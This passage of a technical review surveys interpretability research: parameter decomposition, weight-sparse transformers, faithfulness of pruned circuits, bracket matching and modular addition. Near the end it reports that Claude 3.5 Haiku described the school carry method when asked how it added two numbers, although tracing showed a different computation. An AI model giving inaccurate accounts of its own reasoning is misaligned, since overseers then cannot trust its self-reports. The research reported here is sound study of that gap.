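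The same query subcomponent, 316, also takes part in a second behaviour, with key 119. Key 119 is important at only 16% of tokens, mainly brackets, punctuation and line breaks. When it is active, its interaction with query 316 draws attention to these tokens, often from further away, and each head does this over a different range. This may help the model close brackets or continue a list. The role of query 316 is therefore only to contribute a nearly constant query, and the keys and the distance determine where the attention goes.

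VPD is less informative about parts of a network that are always active, because it separates parts largely by finding inputs on which the network needs one but not another. If a network used two directions on every token, there would be many ways to split them into two subcomponents, all with the same importance values. The penalties would do little to favor one split over another.

### "The princess lost her crown"

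For a pronoun example, Bushnaq and colleagues used the sentence "The princess lost her crown." After "lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. To trace this prediction through the network, they calculated attributions between subcomponents:

attribution = effect of a small change in the source on the target × activation of the source × causal importance of the source

The attributions measure only direct effects and leave out any that pass through other subcomponents. The strongest attributions to "her" come from two pathways.

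One pathway starts at "princess". Two feedforward subcomponents in layer 0 respond to the word. A value subcomponent in layer 3 then picks up information about femaleness, and an output subcomponent adds it to the residual stream at "lost", where it promotes "her". Ablating this output subcomponent in the full model changes the top prediction to "his". The other starts at "lost". Subcomponents in layers 0 and 2 detect a verb and promote pronouns that could follow it.

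The query and key subcomponents that carry the femaleness are active at almost every token, like the previous-token pair in layer 1. The model attends to "princess" here because it is the previous word, not because the query at "lost" selects for someone a pronoun could refer to. All the information specific to this prediction is in the value and output subcomponents. We can't tell from this sentence how the model would find the princess if other words came between her and the verb.

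Bushnaq and colleagues then held the subcomponents fixed and searched for the smallest set that still predicts "her". When they removed everything else, six subcomponents were enough, nearly all of them from the two pathways. When the set also had to predict "her" under random and adversarial masks, they needed 150. The table shows the probability of "her" with each set.

| What happens to the other subcomponents | 6 subcomponents | 150 subcomponents |
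|---|---|---|
| removed | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| random strengths | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| adversarially chosen strengths | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The set of six subcomponents promotes "her" but leaves out the competing computations that promote other words. As a result, it predicts "her" with more confidence than the full model does, which makes it look like a better explanation than it is. It also still works if we replace "princess" with "lady". However, an adversarial search of only four steps is enough to bring the missing computations back. Testing the set with random masks wouldn't have revealed the problem, since the probability of "her" went up.

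The two pathways are still a real, though small, part of the computation. They have the strongest attributions in the set of 150, and the ablation that produced "his" took place in the full model. Bushnaq and colleagues don't try to explain all 150 subcomponents, and the fall to 0.443 suggests that even this set leaves something out. They think the same problem affects much circuit research, because most methods for finding circuits don't test them against adversarial ablations.

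Replacing "princess" with "prince" reveals some of the missing detail. The model then predicts "his" with a probability of 0.512, and the sturdier set has 160 subcomponents, 95 of which also appear at the same positions in the set for "princess". A set of six is again enough if everything else is removed. The subcomponents in it that carry gender respond to both male and female contexts, though more often to male ones. When Bushnaq and colleagues ran the princess sentence with only these six, the model predicted "his". They suspect that "his" is the default and that information about femaleness overrides it.

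### A more specific query

Some queries in this model are specialized. Given the text "<u, v", the model predicts ">" with probability 0.547. In layer 1, the always-active query 316 helps carry information about the opening bracket to "v". Some of this information then helps form a layer 2 query that matches key subcomponents that respond to opening brackets and similar symbols.

Ablating the relevant output subcomponents of layer 2 lowered the probability of ">" to 0.02 and raised that of ")" from 0.079 to 0.279. The model still predicted a closing bracket but could no longer determine which kind. "Looks for an opening bracket" is a fair short description of what the query contributes, but the full explanation again needs many subcomponents (158), and a smaller set of 14 fails under adversarial masks.

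### Editing the weights by hand

If a subcomponent has a separate job, we should be able to change it without affecting much else. Bushnaq and colleagues tried this with emoticons. They found six subcomponents in a feedforward matrix of layer 2 that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but not to the same character elsewhere. They kept the read direction of one of them and replaced its write direction with one that promotes the letter "o". The edited model tended to turn emoticons into surprised faces, ":o".

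They compared the hand edit with LoRA, a common method that trains a small addition to a weight matrix. Compared with the hand edit, LoRA trained on 10 examples changed the model's other predictions less on text near emoticons but more on text in general. With 947 examples, LoRA changed them less on both. The hand edit needed no training examples of its own, so it could be useful where good examples are scarce, although someone has to decompose the model first. Bushnaq and colleagues say they cherry-picked the task because the model had a few subcomponents devoted to it. The edit is good evidence that one subcomponent has a fairly separate job, but it provides little evidence about the other 10,000.

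### Does VPD work on larger models?

A model with 67 million parameters is tiny by current standards, and the first independent tests on larger models are discouraging. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) applied VPD to one matrix in each of three models and compared it with their own method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD).

They first tested whether the parts were interpretable. They gave a language model four texts on which one part was active and a fifth on which a different part was active, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. They then tested whether the parts were useful for editing. For a given feature, they removed the parts that seemed to affect it most and measured how much that feature changed compared with others. They divided this by the same measurement for random parts, so a score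 of 1 is no better than chance.

| | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd text found, VPD | 37% | 20% | 22% |
| Odd text found, ASPD | 68% | 62% | 57% |
| Editing score, VPD | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Editing score, ASPD | 3.1 | 2.7 | 6.7 |

Many very small importance values may be noise. Bushnaq and colleagues' interpretability scores improved drastically when they ignored values below 0.1. When Cao and colleagues did the same, the scores for the two larger models stayed close to chance. They think the main problem is that VPD learns from the network's final output, which is a long way from a matrix in the middle of a deep model. Adding a term that makes the parts reproduce the matrix's own output slightly raised the scores for finding the odd text, to 43%, 25% and 24%.

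The comparison may still be somewhat unfair to VPD. Cao and colleagues had every method use an average of 32 parts per token for a single matrix, while the Goodfire decomposition used 205 for 24 matrices, or fewer than nine per matrix. None of the three matrices was a query projection. Bushnaq and colleagues also expected the method to need changes for larger models. But until someone gets better results, there is no good evidence that VPD finds meaningful parts in models of this size.

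ASPD does better partly because it has fewer requirements to meet. It learns a list of features for the residual stream and pairs each one with a rank-one part of the matrix, which is switched on only when its feature is active. The active parts have to reproduce the matrix's output on real text, but the parts don't have to add up to the matrix, and the network doesn't have to keep working whichever inactive parts are included. Cao and colleagues left out the last two requirements because adding them had mixed or negative effects on their scores. But the scores don't detect the problem these two requirements are meant to prevent. A separate network selects which parts to switch on, and it may perform some of the computation that the explanation attributes to the weights, as in the lookup table.

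Cao and colleagues tested the method's specific claims about queries on the original weights. They decomposed all 72 attention and feedforward matrices of GPT-2 small and looked at the indirect-object circuit. In one of its induction heads, they found a query part active on names and a key part active on tokens following names. Removing the pair suppressed the head's induction pattern. In one of the heads that copy information about the repeated name, removing another query-key pair greatly reduced attention to that name. These parts are less specific than the circuit's description might suggest. For instance, the key part in the induction head represents "token following a name" rather than "token following John".

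### Sparse Weight Decomposition

In August 2026, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, proposed a cheaper way to split a matrix. They approximate W by a product ST of two matrices that consist mostly of zeros. For typical inputs h, the method minimises

average of |Wh − STh|², with at most K nonzero entries in S and T together

Each row of T and the matching column of S form a rank-one unit that reads from a few entries of the input and writes to a few entries of the output. The method assigns no causal importances, so the same units are present on every input. To find a circuit, Yan and colleagues rank the units by their estimated effect on a task, keep the highest-ranked ones and replace the activations of the rest with their averages.

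Sparse Weight Decomposition needed only a few thousand tokens of text to closely approximate one matrix of GPT-2 small, whereas transcoders needed about a million. Yan and colleagues also tested VPD in its original form, but its predictions never came close enough to the model's for a fair comparison of circuits. So they trained it to match the matrix's output instead, the same kind of change that Cao and colleagues had tried. Sparse Weight Decomposition needed fewer connections than this version of VPD or the transcoder to preserve performance on four tasks, including the indirect-object task and gendered pronouns. The advantage also held for a single matrix in Qwen3.5-27B, a much larger model.

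When Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and feedforward matrices in their version of GPT-2 small, the errors added up, and the loss was 3.90. Further training of the nonzero entries reduced it to 3.44. But, as with the sparse attention of Draye and colleagues, the resulting circuits may not be the ones GPT-2 originally used.

Yan and colleagues also tested a unit from a query projection. In one attention head, their approximation reproduced the original attention pattern closely, with an average KL divergence of 0.04. Removing query unit 266 moved much of the attention to the first token and raised the divergence to 2.5. The unit mattered for that prompt, but we can't infer its job from a large effect on one prompt. Yan and colleagues warn against treating every unit as independent or as having a single meaning, since they found that units in feedforward layers often interact.

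A circuit with few connections isn't necessarily easy to understand either, because each connection leads to a single entry of a vector rather than to a feature. For W_Q, the number of nonzero entries also depends on how we write the matrix. A unit that writes to three entries of the query in one version of a head can write to all of them in an equivalent version. Sparse Weight Decomposition could therefore find different units in two versions of a model that behave identically.

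## Can a network be trained so that its individual weights are readable?

Parameter decomposition looks for simple parts in weight matrices that were not trained to be simple. The alternative is to encourage simplicity during training. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025) by training transformers in which nearly every weight is zero. They reasoned that if each neuron can read from and write to only a few entries of the residual stream, the network cannot easily spread one concept over many entries.

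### Training with most weights at zero

Gao and colleagues trained their networks on Python code. After each ordinary optimiser step, the training program kept the largest entries of every weight matrix and set the rest to zero. It started with all the weights and gradually lowered the share it kept, usually over the first half of training. A zeroed weight could return if a later step made it large enough. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The networks also zero about three quarters of the entries in their activations, including queries, keys and values.

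Sparsity removes much of the ambiguity in W_Q, because most ways of rewriting a head turn zeros into nonzero entries. The original trophy head has three nonzero entries in W_Q and W_K together, while the rewritten version, whose first key row compared nouns with commas, has five. A limit of three would allow only the original. We can still reorder the entries of the queries and keys or flip their signs, but we generally can't mix them. A single entry of a query can therefore have its own meaning, which it lacks in a standard transformer. According to *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, the main advantage of the approach is that it rules out interference weights in a very straightforward way.

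To find out which parts of a model perform a task, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two possible next tokens. They define a node as a single neuron, a single entry of a query, key or value, or a single entry that a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. For each task, a pruning program learns an on-off switch for every node by minimising

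loss on the task + c × number of nodes left on

where c is a constant. Nodes that are off keep their average value over the training text. The result is the smallest circuit the program can find with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%.

The program selects a circuit for being sufficient for the task, so its sufficiency is weak evidence by itself. Gao and colleagues therefore also ran the reverse test, ablating only the circuit. Performance on the tasks became much worse, so the circuits are necessary too.

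### Closing a quotation mark

In Python, a string that opens with a double quotation mark has to close with one, and likewise for single marks. One model does this with a circuit of 12 nodes and 9 edges:

1. In the first feedforward layer, one neuron is positive on either kind of opening mark. Another is positive on double marks and negative on single ones.
2. At the opening mark, a later attention head uses the first neuron as its key and the second as its value.
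3. At the end of the string, the head's query is positive, so it matches the key and the head attends to the opening mark. It copies the value, which raises the logit of the double mark if it is positive and of the single mark if it is negative.

The query is nearly the same at every token, so only the key selects the opening quotation mark. When Gao and colleagues replaced the query with a constant throughout the training text, the loss rose by 0.000026 nats per token, compared with 0.000147 when they set it to zero. W_Q's readable role here is only to supply a positive number. The key also does all the selection for the almost-always-active query subcomponent that Bushnaq and colleagues found.

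The two neurons, the query-key pair and the value entry have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Some of these nodes mean the same thing throughout the training text, but others don't. Gao and colleagues chose this circuit and the two below because the circuits looked simple, and spent about a day of a researcher's time on each.

### Queries for nesting depth and variable names

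The second task is to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether that list is inside another. One head has constant keys and a query near zero, so it attends equally to all earlier tokens. Its values are high at opening brackets, and their average measures nesting depth. A second head uses this measure as its query. If the query is large enough, the head attends to the context and promotes a double bracket. Otherwise, nearly all its attention goes to an attention sink, a learned extra option that lets a head attend to nothing. The second head's query depends on the preceding text, but it works as a threshold and doesn't search for any particular token.

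The explanation also predicts mistakes. If each opening bracket has a value of 1, two brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1. But two brackets among 40 tokens give only 0.05, so the model should close a long nested list as if it were flat. Gao and colleagues confirmed that the full, unpruned model fails on long nested lists. They also got it to close a flat list with two brackets by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before the list.

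The third circuit comes closest to resolving a reference. The model has to track whether a variable called "current" is a set or a string. One head copies the variable's name to the token where the code gives it a value, such as "set()". When "current" appears again, a second head uses the name as both query and key, attends to "set()" and copies the type. Its query projection could fairly be described as looking for where the variable was defined. However, every example in this task uses the same variable name, so the task doesn't show whether the head could tell two variables apart. Gao and colleagues call this circuit only partially interpretable.

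### Circuit size and the cost of sparsity

Circuits in a sparse model had, on average across the tasks, about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense model with the same loss on the training text. Part of this difference comes from how edges are counted. If 10 neurons in a dense model each read from the same 10 entries, that counts as 100 edges, whereas a sparse model has only the edges it kept. But having few edges also makes it possible to draw the whole quotation-mark circuit on one page.

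With the total number of weights fixed, making more of them zero gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. A wider model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and predicts better, but sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and use as dense models of similar ability. Graphics processors are designed to multiply solid blocks of numbers. One common chip performs about 989 trillion operations per second on such blocks, but only about 60 trillion on the circuits that can handle scattered nonzero weights. Gao and colleagues expect better software to help, but they think sparse networks of this kind will never be as efficient as dense ones.

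Gao and colleagues also had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and a year later Barez and colleagues still describe this as a challenge. Gao and colleagues therefore hope for a series of readable models up to the ability of GPT-3, rather than proposing to train leading models this way. Researchers could use these readable models to learn what to look for in larger ones. Gao and colleagues accept that the circuits behind complex behaviour would be very large, and that some of this behaviour may have no simple description.

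### When pruning finds the wrong circuit

A small circuit can perform a task differently from the full model. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained sparse models on simple English stories and pruned them in nearly the same way. On two tasks, the sparse models usually had smaller circuits than a dense model, measured this time by number of nodes. On a third task, telling questions from statements, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

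One task was to choose "he" or "she" after a phrase such as "when Rita" followed by an action. In the full model, an attention head attends strongly from the last token to the name. The pruned circuit uses the same head but none of the head's query or key nodes, so the head attends equally to every token. The circuit still works because the values it kept are large on names and close to zero elsewhere. A reader of the circuit would conclude that the head's query weights (W_Q) have no part in choosing the pronoun, although the full model uses selective attention at this step.

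Drori also made up a nonsense task, in which the model should continue with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning found a circuit that did this with over 95% accuracy, using about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the real pronoun task. The larger size is somewhat reassuring, but pruning can evidently produce a circuit for something the model doesn't do, by removing selected computations.

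The choice of examples also affects which circuit pruning finds. In another task, the model must choose "him" or "her" for the first of two people in a text. Drori pruned with examples in which the two had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by using the second person's gender and choosing the other pronoun. Of 100 pruning runs that differed only in their random seeds, 77 reached the target loss. Many of these circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero when both people had the same gender. The full model gave it 81% on average, so it can't have been using that shortcut.

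Drori set removed nodes to zero, which probably made the problem worse, while Gao and colleagues set them to their averages. With averages, the pronoun circuits had around 100 nodes, and Drori thinks these circuits may be more faithful. These results count against the pruning method, not sparse training. Gao and colleagues also say that their circuits don't meet the strictest standard, which would require replacing each irrelevant node with any value it takes on real text.

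### Testing single weights

Researchers can avoid pruning by studying a weight in the intact network and testing whether it has one describable use on all kinds of text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, automated this. They first ablate a weight and find the tokens where the predictions change most. From these tokens, a language model generates usually 100 descriptions of when the weight matters. Each description is a short program that can check the current token and up to eight tokens on either side.

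To test a description, they remove the weight everywhere except where the description holds, and then everywhere except where it doesn't:

recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight only where the description holds − normal loss) / (loss without the weight − normal loss)

inverse = 1 − (loss with the weight only where it does not hold − normal loss) / (loss without the weight − normal loss)

Suppose that removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If keeping the weight only on tokens where the description holds leaves the loss 0.0001 above its original value, recovery is 0.9. The inverse score is 0.2 if keeping the weight only on the other tokens leaves the loss 0.0008 above that value. A description passes if recovery is at least 0.75, the inverse score is at most 0.25, and it holds for no more than half of all tokens. A description that matched a random 40% of tokens would fail because it would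 recover only about 40% of the effect.

One weight in Gao and colleagues' model matters when the current token is "import" or "from", which Python uses to load other code. This description has a recovery of 100% and an inverse score of 0%.

The best of 100 descriptions could fit one body of text by luck, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim repeat the test on text that the language model hasn't seen. A weight counts toward their robust rate only if it passes on this held-out text and scores reliably above the level of an uninterpretable weight.

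| Model | Nonzero weights that pass the robust test |
|---|---|
| sparse, Python code (Gao and colleagues) | 15% |
| sparse, simple stories (Drori) | 9.6% |
| dense, simple stories (Drori) | 1.5% |
| dense, general text (Pythia-70M) | 0.4% |

The study's abstract gives a higher range for sparse models, 12% to 31%. The upper end is twice the highest figure in the table, so the range must come from a less strict count than the robust rate. The conference version gives 17% to 35% for sparse models and 5% to 9% for dense ones, based on a single check on held-out text. Most of the dense models' successes disappear under the robust test. When Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim rescored the weights on ten separate samples, about 85% to 90% of the variation between weights in the sparse models was stable, compared with 47% in Pythia.

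Replacing the language model that writes the descriptions changed the rates by up to about 30 percentage points, but the order of the four models stayed the same. The rates could also be too low, because a short program that looks at nearby tokens can't express something like "this phrase refers to a person". The difference between sparse and dense models is therefore better established than any of the percentages. Weights that affect the loss more were more likely to pass.

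The sampled weights came from feedforward layers, so the rates don't measure how many entries of a query projection would pass. The descriptions also cover only when a weight matters, not what it computes. For example, "Matters at 'import' and 'from'" could describe a weight that helps to predict the name of a code library or one that prevents some unrelated mistake.

Descriptions of single weights can add detail to a neuron's role. In Gao and colleagues' model, one neuron is active mainly on numbers, and its nine input weights matter for different kinds of number, such as those with one, two or three digits. Another weight belongs to the circuit for closing strings and makes the model less likely to predict a quotation mark while a string is still open. The best description of this weight scored −0.98, on a scale where 1 is perfect, when descriptions could check only the current token, and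 0.83 when they could also check the preceding eight tokens. Whether a weight counts as interpretable can therefore depend on what its description is allowed to mention.

### Does a dense network work the same way?

The bracket experiment is a hint that dense models may use the same circuits as sparse ones. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long nested lists, as they would if they too averaged over the context. Gao and colleagues also found that sparse and dense models have trouble with largely the same tokens. Their losses on individual tokens were about as strongly correlated as those of two dense models trained from different random seeds. But networks can make similar errors for different reasons, so neither result shows that the circuits are the same.

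Circuits are difficult to compare directly. Sheng and Fu compared the top ten heads of a dense model with those of a 75% sparse one (far less sparse than the models above), and the overlap depended on how they broke ties. They measured overlap as the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items across the two lists. It was 0.666 with a fixed rule, equivalent to sharing eight heads out of ten, and 0.028 with random tie-breaking, equivalent to sharing about half a head. When they compared groups of connections instead of heads, the overlap was 0.163, hardly more than the 0.155 expected by chance.

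Whether to merge each head's query and key nodes mattered less. Sheng and Fu extracted circuits both ways, and the circuits' relative sizes barely changed, though circuits of the same size can contain different parts.

Draye and colleagues made the attention of a trained GPT-2 sparse and compared the most important heads before and after. The overlap was limited but reliably above chance. They consider the limited overlap unsurprising, since they aimed to reorganise the computation rather than preserve the original circuit.

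Gao and colleagues tried to link the two kinds of network by training a sparse model alongside an already trained dense one, with learned translations called bridges between them. Before each attention or feedforward layer, one bridge converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and another converts them back. Training rewards accurate translations. It also rewards hybrids, which start in one model and finish in the other, for making the same predictions as the dense model.

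They then changed single nodes in the sparse model and used the bridge to translate each change to the dense model. In one experiment, a string in the text opened with a double quotation mark. They set the node for the type of mark to its value for a single quotation mark, which changed many entries of the dense model's activations and made it much more likely to predict a single mark. In the other experiment, they changed a node to indicate that a line of code began with "while" instead of "return". A "while" line needs a colon at the end, and the dense model became more likely to predict one, but the effect was weaker.

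These experiments show that a readable node can point to a direction that affects the dense model's output in the expected way. They don't show that the dense model computes this information with the same queries and keys. The hybrids also switch between models only once, so no sparse layer has dense layers both before and after it.

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) compressed a readable network into a dense one. They trained a small model on children's stories and let only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each feedforward layer be active at a time. The model's weights are not sparse, but its neurons are much easier to interpret than those of a dense model. Given a description of a neuron, a language model could tell which texts activated it 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in a dense model with the same loss.

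Korznikov and colleagues then trained an ordinary dense layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of these sparse layers. The activity of a typical sparse neuron was concentrated in about 20 dense neurons, and each dense neuron drew on about 150 sparse ones. One dense neuron combined four unrelated functions, including predicting body parts after "own" and expressions of time after "upon". Each dense neuron's weights still resembled an average of the weights of the sparse neurons it drew on, with larger contributors counting for more. The similarity was typically 0.60, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, compared with 0.15 for a shuffled version.

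This is good evidence that unreadable weights can be mixtures of readable ones. But the dense layer was trained to imitate a readable layer, unlike the layers of an ordinary network, and we can't recover the readable weights from the mixture without already knowing them. Korznikov and colleagues made only the feedforward layers sparse, so they didn't test whether a dense query projection mixes simpler queries in the same way.

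## Could the network be computing something quite different from the story told about it?

Drori's pruned circuit for "he" and "she" was readable but didn't work the way the full model does. Explanations of whole networks could also be readable but wrong. Some of the best evidence for this comes from tasks so simple that most people would assume they know how a network should do them.

### Matching brackets without a stack

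In "([", the next closing bracket has to be "]", and in "([]" it has to be ")". Programmers usually handle this with a stack, a list in which items are added and removed only at the top. Each opening bracket goes on top and comes off when its partner arrives, so the top bracket is always the next one to close. A transformer could do much the same with an attention head that attends to the last unmatched opening bracket. Other researchers had found heads like this in trained networks and worked out how to build one by hand.

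In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked whether a transformer that is good at brackets needs such a head. They studied two-layer networks. For their first theorem, they assumed that the first layer supplies only each bracket's type and nesting depth.

A matched pair such as "[]" makes no difference to what may come later. Whatever the second layer's head copies from the opening bracket therefore has to cancel what it copies from the closing one. Before normalisation, a token contributes its value multiplied by e to the power of its score, so the requirement is

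e^s₁ v₁ + e^s₂ v₂ = 0

where s₁ and v₁ are the score and value of the opening bracket, and s₂ and v₂ are those of its partner. The two values must point in opposite directions, and the scores must satisfy

s₁ − s₂ = log(length of v₂ / length of v₁)

The right-hand side depends only on the pair, so the difference between the two scores must be the same whichever closing bracket the head is attending from. Wen and colleagues call this the balance condition and prove that, under minor assumptions, a network of this kind can't predict optimally at every length without it. If a pair left a remainder, inserting the pair enough times would make the remainder outweigh everything else, including the information about which bracket was still open. They also prove that the condition is sufficient if the first layer's vectors are suitable and the feedforward part is large enough. For texts of limited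 length, a network can tolerate a small imbalance, but the longer the texts, the smaller the imbalance has to be.

Many attention patterns meet the balance condition but don't resemble a stack. The simplest is uniform attention, where all scores are zero and the head attends equally to every token. Suppose "(" has the value A and ")" has −A, while the "[" inside it has B and its partner has −B. For "([]", the values add up to A + B − B = A, which leaves only the unmatched bracket's value. For "([", they add up to A + B, and the feedforward part has to detect that B's bracket is deeper and must close first. When the researchers trained networks with attention fixed to be uniform, accuracy was above 99%. The bracket counter that Gao and colleagues found in a sparse network also averages over the context.

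We would learn nothing about brackets from a picture of this head's attention. The network still tracks what a stack would hold, because the sum contains every unmatched bracket, marked with its depth. It would therefore be correct to say that this layer tracks the open brackets, but wrong to say that this head looks for the last one.

### Forty training runs

Training may never find a solution that exists in theory, so Wen and colleagues trained small transformers, with one head per layer, on text with two kinds of bracket nested up to four deep. All of them chose the right closing bracket at least 97% of the time. The researchers then compared the second layer's attention across 40 random starts, using the text "]](((())))". They measured variation as the sum of the squared differences between two networks' attention proportions.

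| What they compared | Average variation |
|---|---|
| standard networks with position information | 2.20 |
| standard networks without position information | 2.27 |
| purely random attention patterns | 2.85 |
| networks whose first layer gives only type and depth | 0.24 |

The attention patterns of two networks that had both learned the task differed almost 80% as much as two random patterns would. Most of the patterns were not stack-like, so the stack-like heads that earlier researchers found seem to be the exception.

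The figures in the table come from a single text of 16 brackets. In the last row, networks with a restricted first layer agreed far more closely, which shows that the variation depends heavily on how much freedom the first layer has. Even in those networks, the pattern changed with how the first layer encoded type and depth, and it usually didn't resemble a stack.

A clear attention pattern can also mislead. Wen and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer to output its input unchanged, which it did with over 96% accuracy. One of its heads attended only to closing brackets, which doesn't help in copying text, even though it looks like a role. The residual stream can carry each token to the output without any attention.

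### Two networks that share a weight matrix

A second theorem concerns individual weight matrices. Wen and colleagues consider two transformers of the same size that do different things, and a much larger one with random weights, which is wider and has four times as many layers. They choose any weight matrix in the large network, such as a query projection. They prove that, with high probability, we can set some of the large network's weights to zero so that it closely imitates the first transformer, or set others to zero so that it closely imitates the second, and the chosen matrix will be the same in both cases. Inspecting that matrix alone therefore can't show which transformer the pruned network imitates.

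The proof works because the imitation needs only half of the layers. The other half just pass their input along, and these idle layers can be at any depth, so we can always arrange for the chosen matrix to be in one of them.

This makes the theorem less alarming than it sounds. The shared matrix may have no real role in either network, which an ablation could reveal. The theorem also shows only that such networks exist, not that training would produce them. It requires limits on the size of the weights and inputs, and a slightly modified normalising step. It does rule out any general method for reading a network's function from a single matrix. For W_Q there was already a simpler reason to doubt such methods, since all its entries can change when the network is rewritten in a form that computes the same thing. Wen and colleagues criticise methods that examine one component at a time, but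 accept that researchers may still understand a particular network at the level of circuits.

### Addition on a circle

Modular addition is addition on a clock face. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 is 2. As Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, recount, Nanda and colleagues showed in 2023 that transformers can learn to do this with trigonometry. The network places each number a on a circle, at the point

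(cos(2πfa/n), sin(2πfa/n))

where n is the number of hours on the clock and f is a frequency, which determines how many times the numbers wrap around the circle. Trained networks use several frequencies at once.

Researchers have proposed two ways a network could combine the points. One, called Clock, multiplies their coordinates to find the point whose angle is the sum of the two angles. The other, called Pizza, adds the points as vectors. With 12 hours and a frequency of 1, the number 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. Clock gives 420°, which is the same as 60°, the position of 2. Pizza gives a vector at 210°, the position of 7, which is halfway between 9 and 5. Doubling this angle in a later step also gives 420°. However, the vector gets shorter as the numbers get further apart, and it vanishes for opposite numbers such as 3 and 9.

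In 2023, Zhong and colleagues concluded that transformers with ordinary attention use Clock and that those with uniform attention use Pizza. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues disagree. They trained hundreds of networks on a clock with 59 hours and studied all the neurons with the same frequency together, rather than one at a time. In both kinds of transformer, the inputs to these neurons formed the flat disc that Pizza predicts. Two dimensions accounted for over 99% of the variation, even in a "Clock" network that Zhong and colleagues had published. The neurons also responded most strongly when the two numbers were close together, which was supposed to distinguish Pizza from Clock. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that Clock could work in principle but doesn't arise naturally.

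If they are right, a precise and elegant explanation of a tiny network was wrong about a central step, even though both methods give the same answers. The explanation was right about the circles, and researchers found the error by measuring the step where the two methods differ.

At a more abstract level, the two kinds of transformer had already looked alike. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes both as using an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, neurons with a frequency of 15 support the right answer and numbers about 4, 8 and 12 hours away, because 59/15 is about 3.9. Neurons with other frequencies support numbers at other spacings, and the right answer gets the most support overall.

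According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), the random starting weights determine which frequencies a network adopts. Two training runs can therefore produce different neurons that use the same method. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) argues that a method's ability to solve the task doesn't explain why training finds it. It also criticises an earlier analysis for assuming from the start that combinations of waves are the right way to describe the weights.

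Grokking is when a network first memorises its training examples and only much later starts getting new ones right. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) describes simple feedforward networks trained on modular addition with so many wrong answers in the training data that they never grokked. One set of networks had an accuracy of 0.40%, but their weights still had a pattern close to square waves, with the right relationship between inputs and output. Idealised networks built from this pattern scored 95.8%. The algorithm was in some sense present in the original weights, but it would have been wrong to conclude from this that the networks were using it successfully.

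### How language models add

Language models also seem to use circles for arithmetic. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) found that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a generalised helix, which winds around as the numbers get larger. Changing this representation affected both addition and subtraction. The paper proposes that the models use the Clock method to turn the helices for a and b into the one for a + b, and supports this with further interventions. The dispute about Clock and Pizza shows that finding the right representation is easier than finding out how a network combines two of them, but it doesn't refute this proposal, because it concerns small networks trained only on modular addition.

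A model's own explanation is no substitute for such experiments. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway approximated the sum, while another used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got this answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

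The model had presumably learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, and had separately learned to add. The school method gives the right answer to every sum, so nobody could have refuted the model's account just by checking its answers.

### Counting the explanations of a small network

In these cases, looking more closely at the network might settle the question. But several explanations might remain even if we could examine everything. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this possibility in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to search very thoroughly.

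Their main example computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each. An explanation consists of the simpler logical steps that lead to XOR, such as AND and OR, and the places in the network where they happen. Méloux and colleagues looked for explanations in two ways:

- Circuit first: They ran every possible subnetwork on its own, with the rest of the network removed, and kept those that computed XOR perfectly. They then listed every way of assigning logical steps to the neurons that was consistent with the neurons' activations.
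- Algorithm first: They took a formula for XOR and tried matching its steps to different groups of neurons. They kept only the matches that passed every intervention in a causal abstraction test.

The first search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of about 536 interpretations each, or 45,543 explanations in total. The second search covered only two formulas and found 159 perfect matches, with some for each.

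Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they are meant to explain the same behaviour by the same kind of simplification, but describe different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. By this definition, most of the explanations they found are incompatible.

Some of these conflicts are less serious than others. For another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of a single circuit. In half of them, one neuron computes "the inputs are not both 1", and in the other half, "neither input is 1". Both fit because the neuron's output is highest when both inputs are 0, lower when one of them is 1, and lowest when both are. Which one it computes depends on where we draw the line between high and low. It might be better to say that the neuron counts the 1s, a description the search excluded because it allowed only logical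 steps with two possible values.

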